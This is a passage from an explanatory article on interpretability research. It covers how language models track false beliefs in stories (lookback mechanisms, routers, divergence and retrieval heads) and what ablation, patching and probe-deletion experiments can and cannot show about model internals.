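*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) gives a starker example of unused information. Its prompts mention two colours for one object, such as a cup that Anna believes is blue but is really red. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe at the position of the colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the colour belonged to Anna's belief or to reality. Yet the part of the activation there that controlled the model's answer did not encode this distinction.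 The probe's success is unsurprising, because the colour word comes right after a phrase like "Anna believes" and attention heads routinely mix information from earlier words into later positions. A monitor built on that probe would appear perfectly accurate but would track information that the answer does not depend on, at least at that position.

### Addresses and pointers

Researchers can find out what a model does with information about characters by copying an activation from its run on one story into its run on another, a technique called activation patching. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) used this technique to reconstruct an algorithm that models use to track characters' beliefs.

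In the researchers' stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model is asked what one of them believes a container holds, and the prompt tells it to answer "unknown" if the character has no belief about the contents. They needed models that could do this reliably. Accuracy was as follows, with and without sentences about who can observe whom.

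| Model | No visibility sentences | With visibility sentences |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.2% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.2% | 91.2% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88.3% | 97.0% |

They analysed the last three, and the layer numbers below are for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers.

A transformer of this kind processes text from left to right, so while it reads the story it has no information about the question to come. Instead of preparing an answer to every possible question, Llama labels the story's key words in a way that makes them easy to find later. The labels are ordering IDs, small codes for whether a word is the first or second of its kind. Bob is character 1, the bottle is object 1 and beer is drink 1. Carla, the cup and coffee are all number 2. Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains:

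1. In layers 20 to 34, the positions of "Carla" and "cup" hold their ordering IDs.
2. The model copies both IDs to the position of "coffee", where they take effect in layers 33 to 38. They act as an address. Next to them is the ID of the drink itself, drink 2, which is the payload, meaning the content to be fetched.
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup again, and the model copies their IDs to the last token position by layer 34. This second copy is the pointer.
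4. An attention head at the last position matches the pointer to the address at "coffee" and retrieves the payload, drink 2.
5. Drink 2 now becomes a pointer in its own right. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses it to find the position labelled drink 2 and fetches the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. Steps 2 to 4 make up the binding lookback, which finds out which drink goes with this character and this object, and step 5 is the answer lookback. The matching uses the ordinary machinery of attention. The pointer is part of the residual stream at the last position, $x_{\text{last}}$, and affects the query there, while the address affects the key at the drink's position. If the lookback works, then

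$$(x_{\text{last}}W_Q)\cdot(x_{\text{coffee}}W_K) \;\gg\; (x_{\text{last}}W_Q)\cdot(x_{\text{beer}}W_K)$$

and nearly all of the head's attention to the two drinks goes to "coffee". The pointer and the address don't have to be identical vectors, as long as they produce a large product after the two matrices have transformed them.

The best evidence for this account comes from an experiment that copies activations between two stories. The researchers paired the story above with one in which Carla first fills the cup with tea, and Bob then fills the bottle with water. The right answer to the question about Carla's cup is "coffee" in the first story and "tea" in the second. They copied the activation at the last position from the tea story into the coffee story, one layer at a time. After layer 56, this changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the activation contains the word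 itself. Between layers 34 and 52, it changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The right drink in the tea story is the first one mentioned, so the copied activation evidently carried "drink 1", which is beer in the coffee story.

For the address, they swapped the two sentences of the story and copied the activation at each drink word from one version to the same word in the other, so only the information about order changed. In layers 33 to 38, this made the model answer "beer" to the question about Carla's cup.

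Changing the IDs at the words for the characters and objects had no effect by itself. The theory predicts this because the pointer and the address are copies of the same IDs and change together, like a locker and its key being renumbered at the same time. When the researchers kept the drink positions fixed, so that only the pointer changed, the model retrieved the wrong drink.

Prakash and colleagues saw the same effects when they replaced only part of each activation. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that 14 of the more than 8,000 dimensions were enough for the address and payload at the drink words. But these are activation dimensions, and the heads that write and read them use whole weight matrices, so we can't infer from this result how few parameters the process needs.

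Another important limitation of these experiments is that no character in the main stories has a false belief. Carla either knows what is in Bob's bottle or doesn't, so the model never has to choose between an outdated value and a current one. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism generalises to BigToM, the collection that contains the story about Noor, where characters do hold false beliefs.

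### How a character's view of events enters

Some of the stories end with a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions". Bob then has a belief about what is in Carla's cup, so the right answer changes from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues propose that Llama handles these stories with a third lookback, the visibility lookback. In their account, Llama forms a code at the visibility sentence for the relation between the two characters, keeps one copy there as an address, and passes another to the words of the question as a pointer.

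They tested this with a pair of stories, one in which a character can observe the other character and one in which she can't. Copying the activations at the visibility sentence from the first story to the second made the model name the drink instead of answering "unknown", but only in layers 10 to 23. Copying the activations at the question worked only after layer 31. In the layers between, neither worked on its own, as one would expect if the pointer came from one story and the address from the other. Copying both sets together worked at every layer from 10 onwards.

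The experiments could not determine what the visibility lookback retrieves, because each story had only two characters. The researchers guess that it retrieves the ordering ID of the character being observed, which would let the model find that character's drink in the same way as before. The mechanism broke down when they stopped the second visibility sentence from attending to earlier sentences. This result is consistent with the guess but doesn't confirm it.

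Steele and colleagues tested the effect of visibility by changing the text of prompts in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Switching which painter Carol saw changed the model's answer about her belief in 99% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B and 99.5% for Mistral-7B. When the prompt stated what Carol believed, adding a clause about what she could see made almost no difference. The models therefore use the stated belief if there is one, and otherwise infer it from what the character saw.

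Models represent stated beliefs and inferred beliefs in overlapping form. Steele and colleagues found the part of an activation that controlled a model's answers about stated beliefs, then tested it on beliefs the model had to infer. They also ran the test in reverse. In base models, the transferred control was 74% to 97% as strong as the original. Each part had eight dimensions, and the two shared roughly three.

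The kind of belief a study uses therefore matters. If the text says what Anna believes, an experiment can find where the model stores her belief without finding the computation the model would otherwise use to work it out.

### Choosing between belief and reality

A false-belief story contains at least two candidate answers. Steele and colleagues asked how a model chooses between them in prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They tested three architectures: Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B.

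The model seems to have a general place for storing a value, which the researchers call the value slot, rather than separate places for beliefs and facts. In the experiments, the part of the activation that controlled answers about Anna's belief also controlled answers about the real colour, with 87% to 95% of its usual strength.

The distinction between belief and reality appears later, at the last token of the question. Steele and colleagues took a small component of the activation at that token from a prompt about someone's belief about a different object in a different colour. When they inserted it into a question that the model would have answered with the cup's real colour, the model always gave the cup's believed colour instead, and never the other object's colour. The component, which they call a router, therefore determines which version of the story the model uses but does not itself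 encode a colour.

A search for directions that change the answer can find directions that the model never uses by itself, so they also checked that the model depends on this component in a normal run. Removing it from OLMo-2-7B reduced the share of correct answers about beliefs from 96% to zero, while removing a random component of the same size left the answers intact.

The prompts were very simple, with a handful of colours and three templates. They tested whether a model can report an attributed belief, not whether it can predict what someone will do.

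### Divergence heads and retrieval heads

Sahin and colleagues used stories in which a character's belief goes out of date to find which attention heads detect that the belief is outdated and which retrieve the answer. These roles are hard to separate with an ordinary pair of stories. If Alice misses an object being moved in one story and sees it in the other, the stories differ both in whether her belief is outdated and in the correct answer.

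They solved this by exchanging the two streets in some of the prompts. Here are the three types of pair, using the taco truck, with the correct answer in brackets:

| What differs | Story the activation comes from | Story that receives it | Predicted new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the belief is outdated | Elm to Juniper, Alice misses it (Elm) | Juniper to Elm, Alice sees it (Elm) | Juniper |
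| The answer | Elm to Juniper, Alice misses it (Elm) | Juniper to Elm, Alice misses it (Juniper) | Elm |
| Both | Elm to Juniper, Alice misses it (Elm) | Elm to Juniper, Alice sees it (Juniper) | Elm |

In the first row, "Elm" is correct in both stories. A head that carried only the street name would leave the answer unchanged. A head that carried the fact that the belief is outdated should push the second story's answer towards that story's old location, Juniper, which is wrong in both stories. The design works the same way as the experiment in which Llama answered "beer".

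For each pair, the researchers copied the output of a single head at the last token from one story to the other and calculated a score:

$$s = \big(f^{*}[y_{\text{new}}] - f^{*}[y_{\text{old}}]\big) - \big(f[y_{\text{new}}] - f[y_{\text{old}}]\big)$$

Here $f[y]$ is the model's logit for the word $y$, the raw value that it later converts into a probability, and $f^{*}[y]$ is the logit after patching. The word $y_{\text{old}}$ is the correct answer in the story that receives the activation, and $y_{\text{new}}$ is the predicted new answer. A positive score means the head moved the model towards $y_{\text{new}}$.

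They repeated this for all 1,920 heads of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, in both directions and with two more stories, one about a friend's newly dyed hair and one about a library book. They then averaged the scores to get a profile for each type of pair, with one number per head.

The heads that responded to whether the belief was outdated were mostly in layers 29 to 35 of the model's 48. The researchers call these divergence heads, because they track whether a representation has diverged from the world. The heads that responded to the answer, which they call retrieval heads, were mostly in layers 36 to 46. The two profiles were only weakly correlated (r = 0.21), and the two sets of top heads shared only five heads.

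When both things changed at once, each head's effect was roughly the sum of its scores from the two separate tests. Across heads, the summed scores correlated with the scores from the combined test at r = 0.98, compared with 0.81 and 0.72 for the scores from each separate test alone. Similarity between heads in the same layer doesn't fully explain this match. In a version of the analysis where the unshuffled correlation was 0.97, shuffling the heads within each layer never gave a correlation above 0.45. Google's Gemma-2-27B-it showed the same order of layers and a correlation of 0.99.

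So two largely separate groups of heads seem to divide the job, with one signalling whether to use the old or the current location and the other retrieving the name. A correlation between profiles doesn't show that the first group directs the second, so Sahin and colleagues tested this separately in Qwen. They calculated the average difference between false-belief and true-belief prompts in the residual stream after layer 41, then added or subtracted four times that difference before the last retrieval heads.

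On false-belief prompts, those heads normally gave 11.5% of their attention to the old location and 3.5% to the current one. After the subtraction, the current location received more attention than the old one. Adding the difference to true-belief prompts had the opposite effect, so the signal influences which location the heads attend to.

The answers changed much less than the attention did. Accuracy on false-belief prompts fell only from 96.9% to 94.2%, about the same as after adding a random vector. On true-belief prompts it fell from 92.9% to 64.4%, whereas a random vector lowered it to 85.8%. One likely reason the answers changed less is that retrieval begins at about layer 36, so the model may already have retrieved part of the answer by layer 41.

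The researchers also measured how much of the shift in the model's preference went through the retrieval heads' queries. Restoring the original queries reversed 21% of the shift on false-belief prompts and 58% on true-belief prompts, compared with 5% and 7% respectively for randomly chosen heads. The retrieval heads' queries therefore carry part of the effect, but on false-belief prompts most of it probably goes through other parts of the model.

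### Photographs and Python variables

If these heads were a system for understanding minds, they should matter less when the question isn't about anyone's mind. To test this, Sahin and colleagues wrote versions about a photograph. Someone photographs the truck on Elm Avenue, the owner then moves it, and the question is where the photograph shows the truck. In the control, the photographer takes the picture after the move.

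They also wrote short Python programs. After the line `b = a.copy()`, changing the list `a` leaves `b` with its old values. After `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so `b` changes too. The copy is like Alice's outdated belief, and the shared list is like the belief of someone who watched the truck move.

The divergence profiles for the three tasks were very similar, with correlations of 0.76 between beliefs and photographs, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.87 between beliefs and code. The photograph and code tasks, which don't ask about a belief, were about as close to the belief task as they were to each other.

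Similar profiles could still hide different signals in the same heads. To check, the researchers took 22 divergence heads and calculated how their outputs differed on average between outdated and up-to-date cases, separately for each task. They then added these differences to the heads' outputs during belief prompts. The figures give the shift towards the alternative answer, beyond what a random vector of the same length produced:

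| Where the direction came from | Shift on belief prompts, in logits |
|---|---:|
| Beliefs | +20.9 |
| Photographs | +23.2 |
| Python variables | +15.6 |

A direction derived entirely from photographs worked slightly better on beliefs than the direction derived from beliefs, and the direction derived from Python was three quarters as strong. Reversing the sign of each vector reversed its effect. Assigning the same vectors to the wrong heads among the 22 produced a shift of at most one logit, so the effect depends on which head receives which vector.

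Transfer to the photograph and Python tasks was weaker. On photograph prompts, the belief direction had 68% of the effect of the photograph direction, and the Python direction had 23%. On Python prompts, the belief and photograph directions had 36% and 39% of the effect of the Python direction. The three tasks share a signal, but the photograph and Python tasks also seem to involve something that the belief direction doesn't capture.

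The stories have a confound: they always mention the outdated location first, so a head that tracks "the belief is outdated" looks the same as one that tracks "the answer is the first location". Sahin and colleagues addressed this in the Python task, where they could move the relevant values. The similarity between the heads' outputs matched the difference between copied and shared lists (r = 0.85) much better than it matched any measure of position (0.21 at most). In a second set of programs, position fitted better than divergence did. But the heads still changed the answer when its position was exactly the same in both programs, so position can't be the whole explanation. The control is convincing for code, and the same control would be useful for stories.

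When a program changed only one element of the original list, the heads still distinguished the copy from the original, even if the question was about an element that was the same in both. "Divergence" may therefore be a slightly misleading name for the signal, which seems closer to "use the stored version" than to "this belief is false".

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) tested language models on prompts where an object had one colour in reality and another in a painting, a film, a memory, a hypothetical situation or somebody's belief. The component that selected one of these alternatives also worked for the others, including belief. The prompts stated the beliefs outright, so the result supports a shared mechanism for choosing a version of events, but not for working out what someone has seen. The models were also small, at around three billion parameters.

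Together, these results are good evidence that models solve simple false-belief tasks with mechanisms they also use for other purposes. That makes strict localisation unlikely for these heads, because damaging them should also impair how a model handles photographs and variables. Sahin and colleagues haven't shown this impairment directly, because they shifted the heads' outputs rather than removing them.

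### The step that is still missing

Sahin and colleagues caution that they used only three story templates and two instruction-tuned models, and did the steering in only one of the models. All of the beliefs were first-order, and no character changed her mind more than once. They also point out that finding shared heads does not rule out belief-specific circuits. Their experiments covered the outputs of attention heads at the last token and left out the feed-forward neurons, where other researchers have looked for social reasoning using contrasts borrowed from brain imaging.

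The last token also comes late in the process. By then the model has read the whole story and inferred that Alice was out of sight when the truck moved, and that information has reached the divergence heads' layers. This inference is the part of the task that most resembles reasoning about a mind, and researchers understand it least. Prakash and colleagues gave the model a sentence stating who could observe whom, but could not determine what the visibility lookback retrieves. Steele and colleagues showed that answers depend on visibility but did not locate the circuit responsible. If models have any machinery specific to minds, this inference is a reasonable place to search for it.

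It is also unclear how the signal stays linked to the right character. Llama's lookbacks use the character's ordering ID as part of the address, which should keep Bob's knowledge separate from Carla's. The divergence signal in Qwen has no known link to a particular character, since the question after each story is about only one. A signal that meant "use the old location", without recording for whom, would pass the standard tests but fail when the question was about someone else. OLMo 2 13B makes this kind of error when it attributes David's outdated belief to Marta, who moved the wine herself. Nobody has looked for divergence heads in that model, so it is unknown whether the cause is the same. Sahin and colleagues suggest testing stories with two characters whose stored information differs, or with three or more possible locations. With only two locations, a pointer to the right one is hard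 to distinguish from a bias towards the older one.

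## What can removing or transplanting a part of a model prove?

Sahin and colleagues shifted the outputs of 22 attention heads but did not remove them. A single removal would not be enough to show whether the heads carry out the reasoning about beliefs. If the model's false-belief score stayed the same, the heads might be irrelevant, or other parts of the model might have compensated. If the score collapsed, the heads might carry out that reasoning, or they might do something simpler that every question requires.

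### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Let $A_T(S)$ be a model's accuracy on task $T$ after a researcher removes a set of parts $S$, and let $A_T(\varnothing)$ be its accuracy when intact. A set of parts is necessary for a task if the model fails without it while everything else stays in place. Removing almost anything does some harm, so the drop in accuracy needs a comparison. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare it with the effect of removing a random set $C$ from the rest of the model, with the same number of parts of each type:

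$$\text{necessity}(S) = \frac{A_T(C) - A_T(S)}{A_T(\varnothing)}$$

The maximum necessity depends on the task. On two-choice questions, a model that can only guess still gets 50% right, so even complete loss of the ability gives a necessity of about 0.5.

A set of parts is sufficient if the behaviour appears when the set is present, given a stated background of other parts. One test keeps $S$ and removes everything else. If $V$ is the set of all parts, the score is

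$$\text{sufficiency}(S) = \frac{A_T(V \setminus S)}{A_T(\varnothing)}$$

A transplant is a much easier test to pass. The researcher copies the activations of $S$ from a donor run into a recipient run that has a different right answer. If $L$ is the logit of the donor's answer minus the logit of the recipient's, the transplant recovers this share of the difference between the runs:

$$\text{recovery}(S) = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{recipient}}}{L_{\text{donor}} - L_{\text{recipient}}}$$

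A value of 1 means that the model's output moved all the way to the donor's answer. This doesn't mean that $S$ could do the task alone, because the rest of the model is intact.

Specificity requires other tasks. If $D_T(S) = A_T(\varnothing) - A_T(S)$ is the drop on task $T$, the most direct measure compares what one removal does to different tasks:

$$D_T(S) - \operatorname*{mean}_{U \neq T} D_U(S)$$

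Li and Subramani's specificity gap keeps the task the same and compares different removals. With $S_T$ for the circuit of task $T$, it is

$$D_T(S_T) - \operatorname*{mean}_{U \neq T} D_T(S_U)$$

These measures of specificity can disagree. If damage disrupts false-belief questions more easily than sums, mild damage anywhere in the model may lower the false-belief score first, and a comparison between tasks will make the damaged part look specific to beliefs. Comparing the effects of damaging different circuits on the same questions avoids this problem, but a circuit can then look specific just because it is larger or more central than the others.

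All these numbers also depend on the metric and the inputs. If a model prefers "drawer" to "cabinet" by six logits, removing a head that contributes five of them leaves its accuracy unchanged. If every story in the test involves a false belief, a general bias towards the old location will look necessary for social reasoning.

### A worked example

Imagine a model that answers two-choice questions about beliefs and about sums. Parts P and Q each retrieve the place where James left his keys, so the model needs only one of them. Part N does the addition. Part R keeps the words of the prompt in order, which both tasks need. The model also has many idle parts, so removing a random set of parts as a control does no harm. When the model can't work out an answer, it guesses.

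| Parts removed | Belief questions | Sums | Necessity for beliefs | Drop on beliefs minus drop on sums |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 100% | – | – |
| P | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| P and Q | 50% | 100% | 0.5 | 50 points |
| R | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| N | 100% | 50% | 0 | −50 points |

R contains nothing about James or his keys, and the model would need it just as much to answer a question about the weather. Someone who removed one part at a time would still conclude that beliefs depend on R and that P and Q are useless.

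Removing P and Q together reveals what they do, but in a real model nobody knows in advance which parts to remove together. The 1,920 attention heads of Qwen2.5-14B form about 1.8 million pairs and more than a billion groups of three.

Now suppose that P and Q are both missing but R is present. Restoring P raises the score on belief questions from 50% to 100%. If P is the only part left in the model, the score stays at 50%. P is therefore sufficient only when R is present, and necessary only when Q is missing.

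Neuroscientists have met real cases like P. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* reports that several studies had found the dentate gyrus unnecessary for retrieving memories. Researchers who relied on those studies alone could have missed that activity in this region can be sufficient to bring a memory back. The article argues that when an animal manages without a region, this shows only that the region is dispensable under the conditions of that experiment.

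### What takes the place of the missing part

Later layers use a head's output, so a researcher who removes the head has to replace that output with something else. Zero ablation replaces it with zero, mean ablation with the head's average output over a set of texts, and resample ablation with the head's output on another text.

These choices can have very different effects. Suppose one number in a head's output is 12 when James saw his sister move the keys and 8 when he missed it. Zero is further from 12 than 8 is, so later layers may treat it as an extreme version of "James missed the move" rather than as a neutral value.

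Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these choices on one scale. Let $a$ be the activation in the current text, $a'$ its value in a matched text with the opposite answer, $m$ the midpoint between them, and $\Delta = a' - a$. Replacing the activation with $v$ then amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the activation as it was, 0 removes the difference between the two texts, and −1 swaps in the value from the opposite text. For the head in the example, the doses are:

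| Replacement value | Story in which James saw the move | Story in which he missed it |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 (zero ablation) | −5 | 5 |
| 10 (mean ablation) | 0 | 0 |
| 8 (from a story in which he missed it) | −1 | 1 |
| 12 (from a story in which he saw it) | 1 | −1 |

In this case, zero ablation pushes the model towards the old location in both stories. False-belief scores would stay the same or even improve, while true-belief scores would fall sharply. A researcher who tested only false beliefs would conclude that the head did nothing.

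The doses of 5 and −5 are also far outside the range that ordinary text produces. Training adjusted the later layers to activations that occur in real text, so their response to an output of zero may be little evidence of how they normally work. Mean ablation has a milder version of the same problem, since this head never produces a 10. A value from another story does occur in real text, but it may not fit the other activations, which still come from the original story. Altering parameters, as Wu and colleagues did in the 0.001% study, can create such mismatches at every token position and in every text.

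Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured one side effect of ablation. Before a model computes its logits, a normalisation step divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so every remaining contribution is divided by less and ends up larger. They studied a head in the small model Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it most supported the correct answer. Resample ablation enlarged the other contributions on 91% of these tokens, mean ablation on 99% and zero ablation on all of them. For another head in the last layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the correct word even though the head had been supporting that word, which could make a helpful head look harmful.

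### Compensation by later layers

In the worked example, Q performed its function throughout. Real models also contain parts that contribute more, or interfere less, when an earlier part is missing.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a certain athlete played. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on another prompt, a later attention layer often contributed more to the original answer. They called this the Hydra effect.

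The researchers distinguished two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is the change in the answer's logit when the layer is removed and every other part keeps its original output. The total effect also includes whatever later layers do in response. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect the damage to spread. Late feed-forward layers contributed to this result. They normally lower the leading answer's logit, and they lowered it less when support for that answer weakened. When a middle layer was removed, the later layers' responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that added 10 to the logit would appear, when removed, to have added only about 3.

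The response happens within a single run and the parameters stay the same, so no learning is involved. Dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network, didn't cause it either, because this model was trained without it.

Rushing and Nanda found similar compensation for individual heads in several model families, this time on ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as

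$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct answer's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the difference of 0.3 is called self-repair. Self-repair was usually partial and varied a lot between tokens, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution. Perhaps 30% of it came from the normalisation step, which cannot detect damage.

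Ahmad and colleagues argue that most apparent repair is not a response to damage at all. They asked four open models whether factual statements were true and found that one or two neurons in each carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They then varied the signal from those neurons in steps and measured the contribution of later parts. A backup that switched on in an emergency would stay flat and then rise. Instead, the contribution $E_r$ of a later part $r$ followed a nearly straight line within the natural range:

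$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is what the part contributes regardless of the signal, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it responds to the signal. Of the 81 later parts the researchers tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and in 52 of these it was negative. These 52 counteract the signal even in an intact model, so removing the signal also removes their counteracting effect. The researchers had picked parts that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold for models in general. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, though the two studies used different models and tasks.

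*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) only partly supports this account. The researchers removed ten information-retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one after another. As Ahmad and colleagues would predict, heads that normally suppress copied words did so less and less, until they had almost stopped. Other heads, known as backup heads, contributed more. But this increase did not occur when the researchers cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backup heads, so its trigger must be less direct.

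A small drop in performance after ablating a part of a model is weak evidence that the part is unimportant. McGrath and colleagues suggest that removing more important components may even do less damage. Researchers can partly correct for this by measuring the part's direct effect, or by also removing other parts that they suspect compensate for it.

### Circuits that every task needs

Li and Subramani tested whether the circuits that researchers find for a task are specific to that task. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating true-or-false expressions, naming the person who receives an object, looking up a colour in a passage, and answering two sets of school science questions. None of the tasks involves social reasoning, but the method would also apply to false-belief stories.

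For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the researchers estimated how much every part of the model affected the answer. Patching each part separately would have taken too many runs, so they used two approximations, EAP-IG and RelP, which multiply the change in a part's activation by an estimate of how sensitive the answer is to that activation. The top 10% of parts formed each example's circuit, and parts that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits formed the task's circuit. They ran this analysis once on whole components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) and once on individual neurons.

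| Unit and method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Reuse is the share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. With EAP-IG, largely the same components mattered for every example of a task, and removing them hurt performance far more than removing the control set. But these components were hardly specific to their task. For example, removing the addition circuit hurt performance on addition about as much as removing the circuits for other tasks did.

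The size of these circuits explains much of this. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuit for an addition example includes all 28 of the model's feed-forward blocks. Removing them all would break almost any ability, like removing R in the worked example. The control set has to come from outside the circuit, so in this case it can't include any feed-forward blocks and can't match the circuit's mix of parts. The gap of 0.7 points is therefore good evidence that these large circuits are not specific, but little evidence about whether a small group of heads could be.

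Li and Subramani tested smaller groups by removing only the components that belonged to one task's circuit but not another's. For most tasks, this harmed performance on the other tasks at least as much as on the task itself. The exception was addition, where removing the exclusive components reduced accuracy on addition by 95% and on the other tasks by 25%.

Neuron circuits were much more specific, but only about 4% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit. Removing these shared neurons still cut the models' accuracy by about half on average. On the task of naming who receives an object, however, removing the neuron circuit did not reduce accuracy.

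A further experiment on Gemma-2-2B, which removed features instead of neurons, suggests why. Features are directions in the activations that a separate network has learned to pick out. Removing the 256 features common to most examples of the naming task left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features made the correct name far less likely. The researchers conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while those that select the name vary between examples. False-belief stories also share a template, so a search for parts that matter in all of them could find those that encode the plot of the Sally-Anne test and miss any that track the belief.

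The search method also made a large difference. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, measured as the number of components they shared divided by the number in at least one of the two. Pairs of EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. The type of ablation mattered less. The main experiments used zero ablation, and the researchers repeated them with mean ablation. The drops for component circuits correlated at 0.97 with the original ones, and the EAP-IG gap rose only to 1.6 points.

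### Removing a direction may leave the information behind

Instead of removing a whole component, researchers often delete only the direction that a probe uses to read some piece of information. If the probe's direction is the unit vector $\hat{w}$, the new activation is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that deleting a probe's direction can leave a model's answers unchanged even when they depend on the information the probe reads. Suppose a model stores a fact $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first number. Deleting the probe's direction gives $h' = (0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a newly trained one can read $y$ from the second number. If the model uses the second number, its answers stay the same even though they depend on $y$. If it uses the first, its answers get worse even though $y$ is still stored in the second.

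Jiang tested this on small models trained from scratch, including transformers and Mamba models, which carry information forward in a running state instead of using attention. One task was to track whether a string of zeros and ones had contained an odd or even number of ones so far (its parity). The others were to follow a sequence of permutations and to count how deeply brackets were nested. Jiang trained each combination of task and architecture four times, for 60 cases in total. In 58 of them, a new probe was within 0.02 of the original accuracy after Jiang deleted one direction.

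Jiang then trained a probe, deleted its direction, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing or until 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone. On parity and permutations, deleting one direction had removed less than 5% of the models' accuracy. Deleting the full set removed 78% to 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture. Deleting equally many random directions removed at most 4%.

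The exception was Mamba on parity, where the average loss was 46% and the training runs varied widely. In one of its four runs, after Jiang deleted 23 directions, a new linear probe read parity no better than chance, yet the model solved the task as well as before. This combination occurred nowhere else in the study. The parity information may have survived in a form that linear probes can't read, so the result doesn't show that the model could do without it.

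Larger pretrained models were harder to test. After extra training on parity, Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M lost 89% and 71% of their above-chance accuracy when Jiang deleted 256 directions. But across the pretrained models and tasks, probe accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases, so even this removal was incomplete in most cases.

These results affect how to interpret experiments on beliefs. Steele and colleagues showed that OLMo-2-7B relies on a component they call a router to answer questions about beliefs. But after they removed it, information about whose view to report might still have been readable elsewhere in the same activation. If removing the router had not changed the model's answers, that result would have been even harder to interpret. Training a new probe after the removal is an easy way to check whether the information is still there.

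The layer where probes read information most accurately may also differ from the layer where deleting it most impairs the model. In Pythia-160M, probes for bracket depth were most accurate after the last of the 12 layers, but deleting the probe's direction had the largest effect four layers earlier, where it lowered performance by 30 percentage points.

### What transplants add

A transplant can reveal parts that have backups, because it supplies information instead of removing it. In a late layer of Mamba-130M, Jiang copied activations between runs with different parities and recovered 97.5% of the difference in logits, even though deleting any single probe direction there had almost no effect. P in the worked example would behave the same way.

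Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, found a similar contrast in BERT, an older model that represents texts but doesn't chat. They trained a classifier to judge from BERT's activations whether an AI had written a text, then selected the most informative values, usually fewer than 1% of the 9,216 available. Copying these values from AI texts into human ones changed the classification about ten times as often as copying random values, but replacing them with their averages left the classifier's accuracy largely intact. They call the signal "easy to inject, hard to erase", but "easy" overstates the result, since the transplants changed only 1% to 8% of classifications.

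Transplants can also mislead, because they can work by a route that the model doesn't normally use. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) studied models that had learned separate operations on strings of digits, such as shifting them left or swapping neighbours. The models could do each operation alone but usually failed to do two in one prompt. Copying in the internal state from a successful run raised accuracy by at least 10 points in 19 of 30 cases, but replacing selected activations with their averages made no difference in any of 32 cases. According to the paper, restoring the right behaviour doesn't show that the original failure came from the place where the transplant went in.

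Jiang also cites work by Makelov and colleagues (2024), in which changing part of an activation shifted a model's answer through a previously dormant pathway. A successful transplant is therefore better evidence when researchers also show that the model uses the same part in a normal run.

### Lessons from damaged chips and brains

In logic, a condition is necessary for something if the thing never happens without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of a locked door that can be opened in the normal way only with the key. Few experiments on brains or models can support such a strong claim, because they test only some of the circumstances in which the thing might happen.

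Motojiro Yoshihara and Motoyuki Yoshihara therefore argued in 2018 that biologists misuse the phrase "necessary and sufficient". According to EASE's *The phrase “necessary and sufficient”* (2018), they also thought the reasoning behind it was often wrong, and would usually replace it with "indispensable and inducing". Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of “necessity and sufficiency”*, reply that geneticists use the phrase as shorthand for the results of different kinds of experiment, not in its logical sense. The shorthand is harmless as long as writers state the conditions. Calling P either "sufficient" or "inducing" without mentioning R would be misleading.

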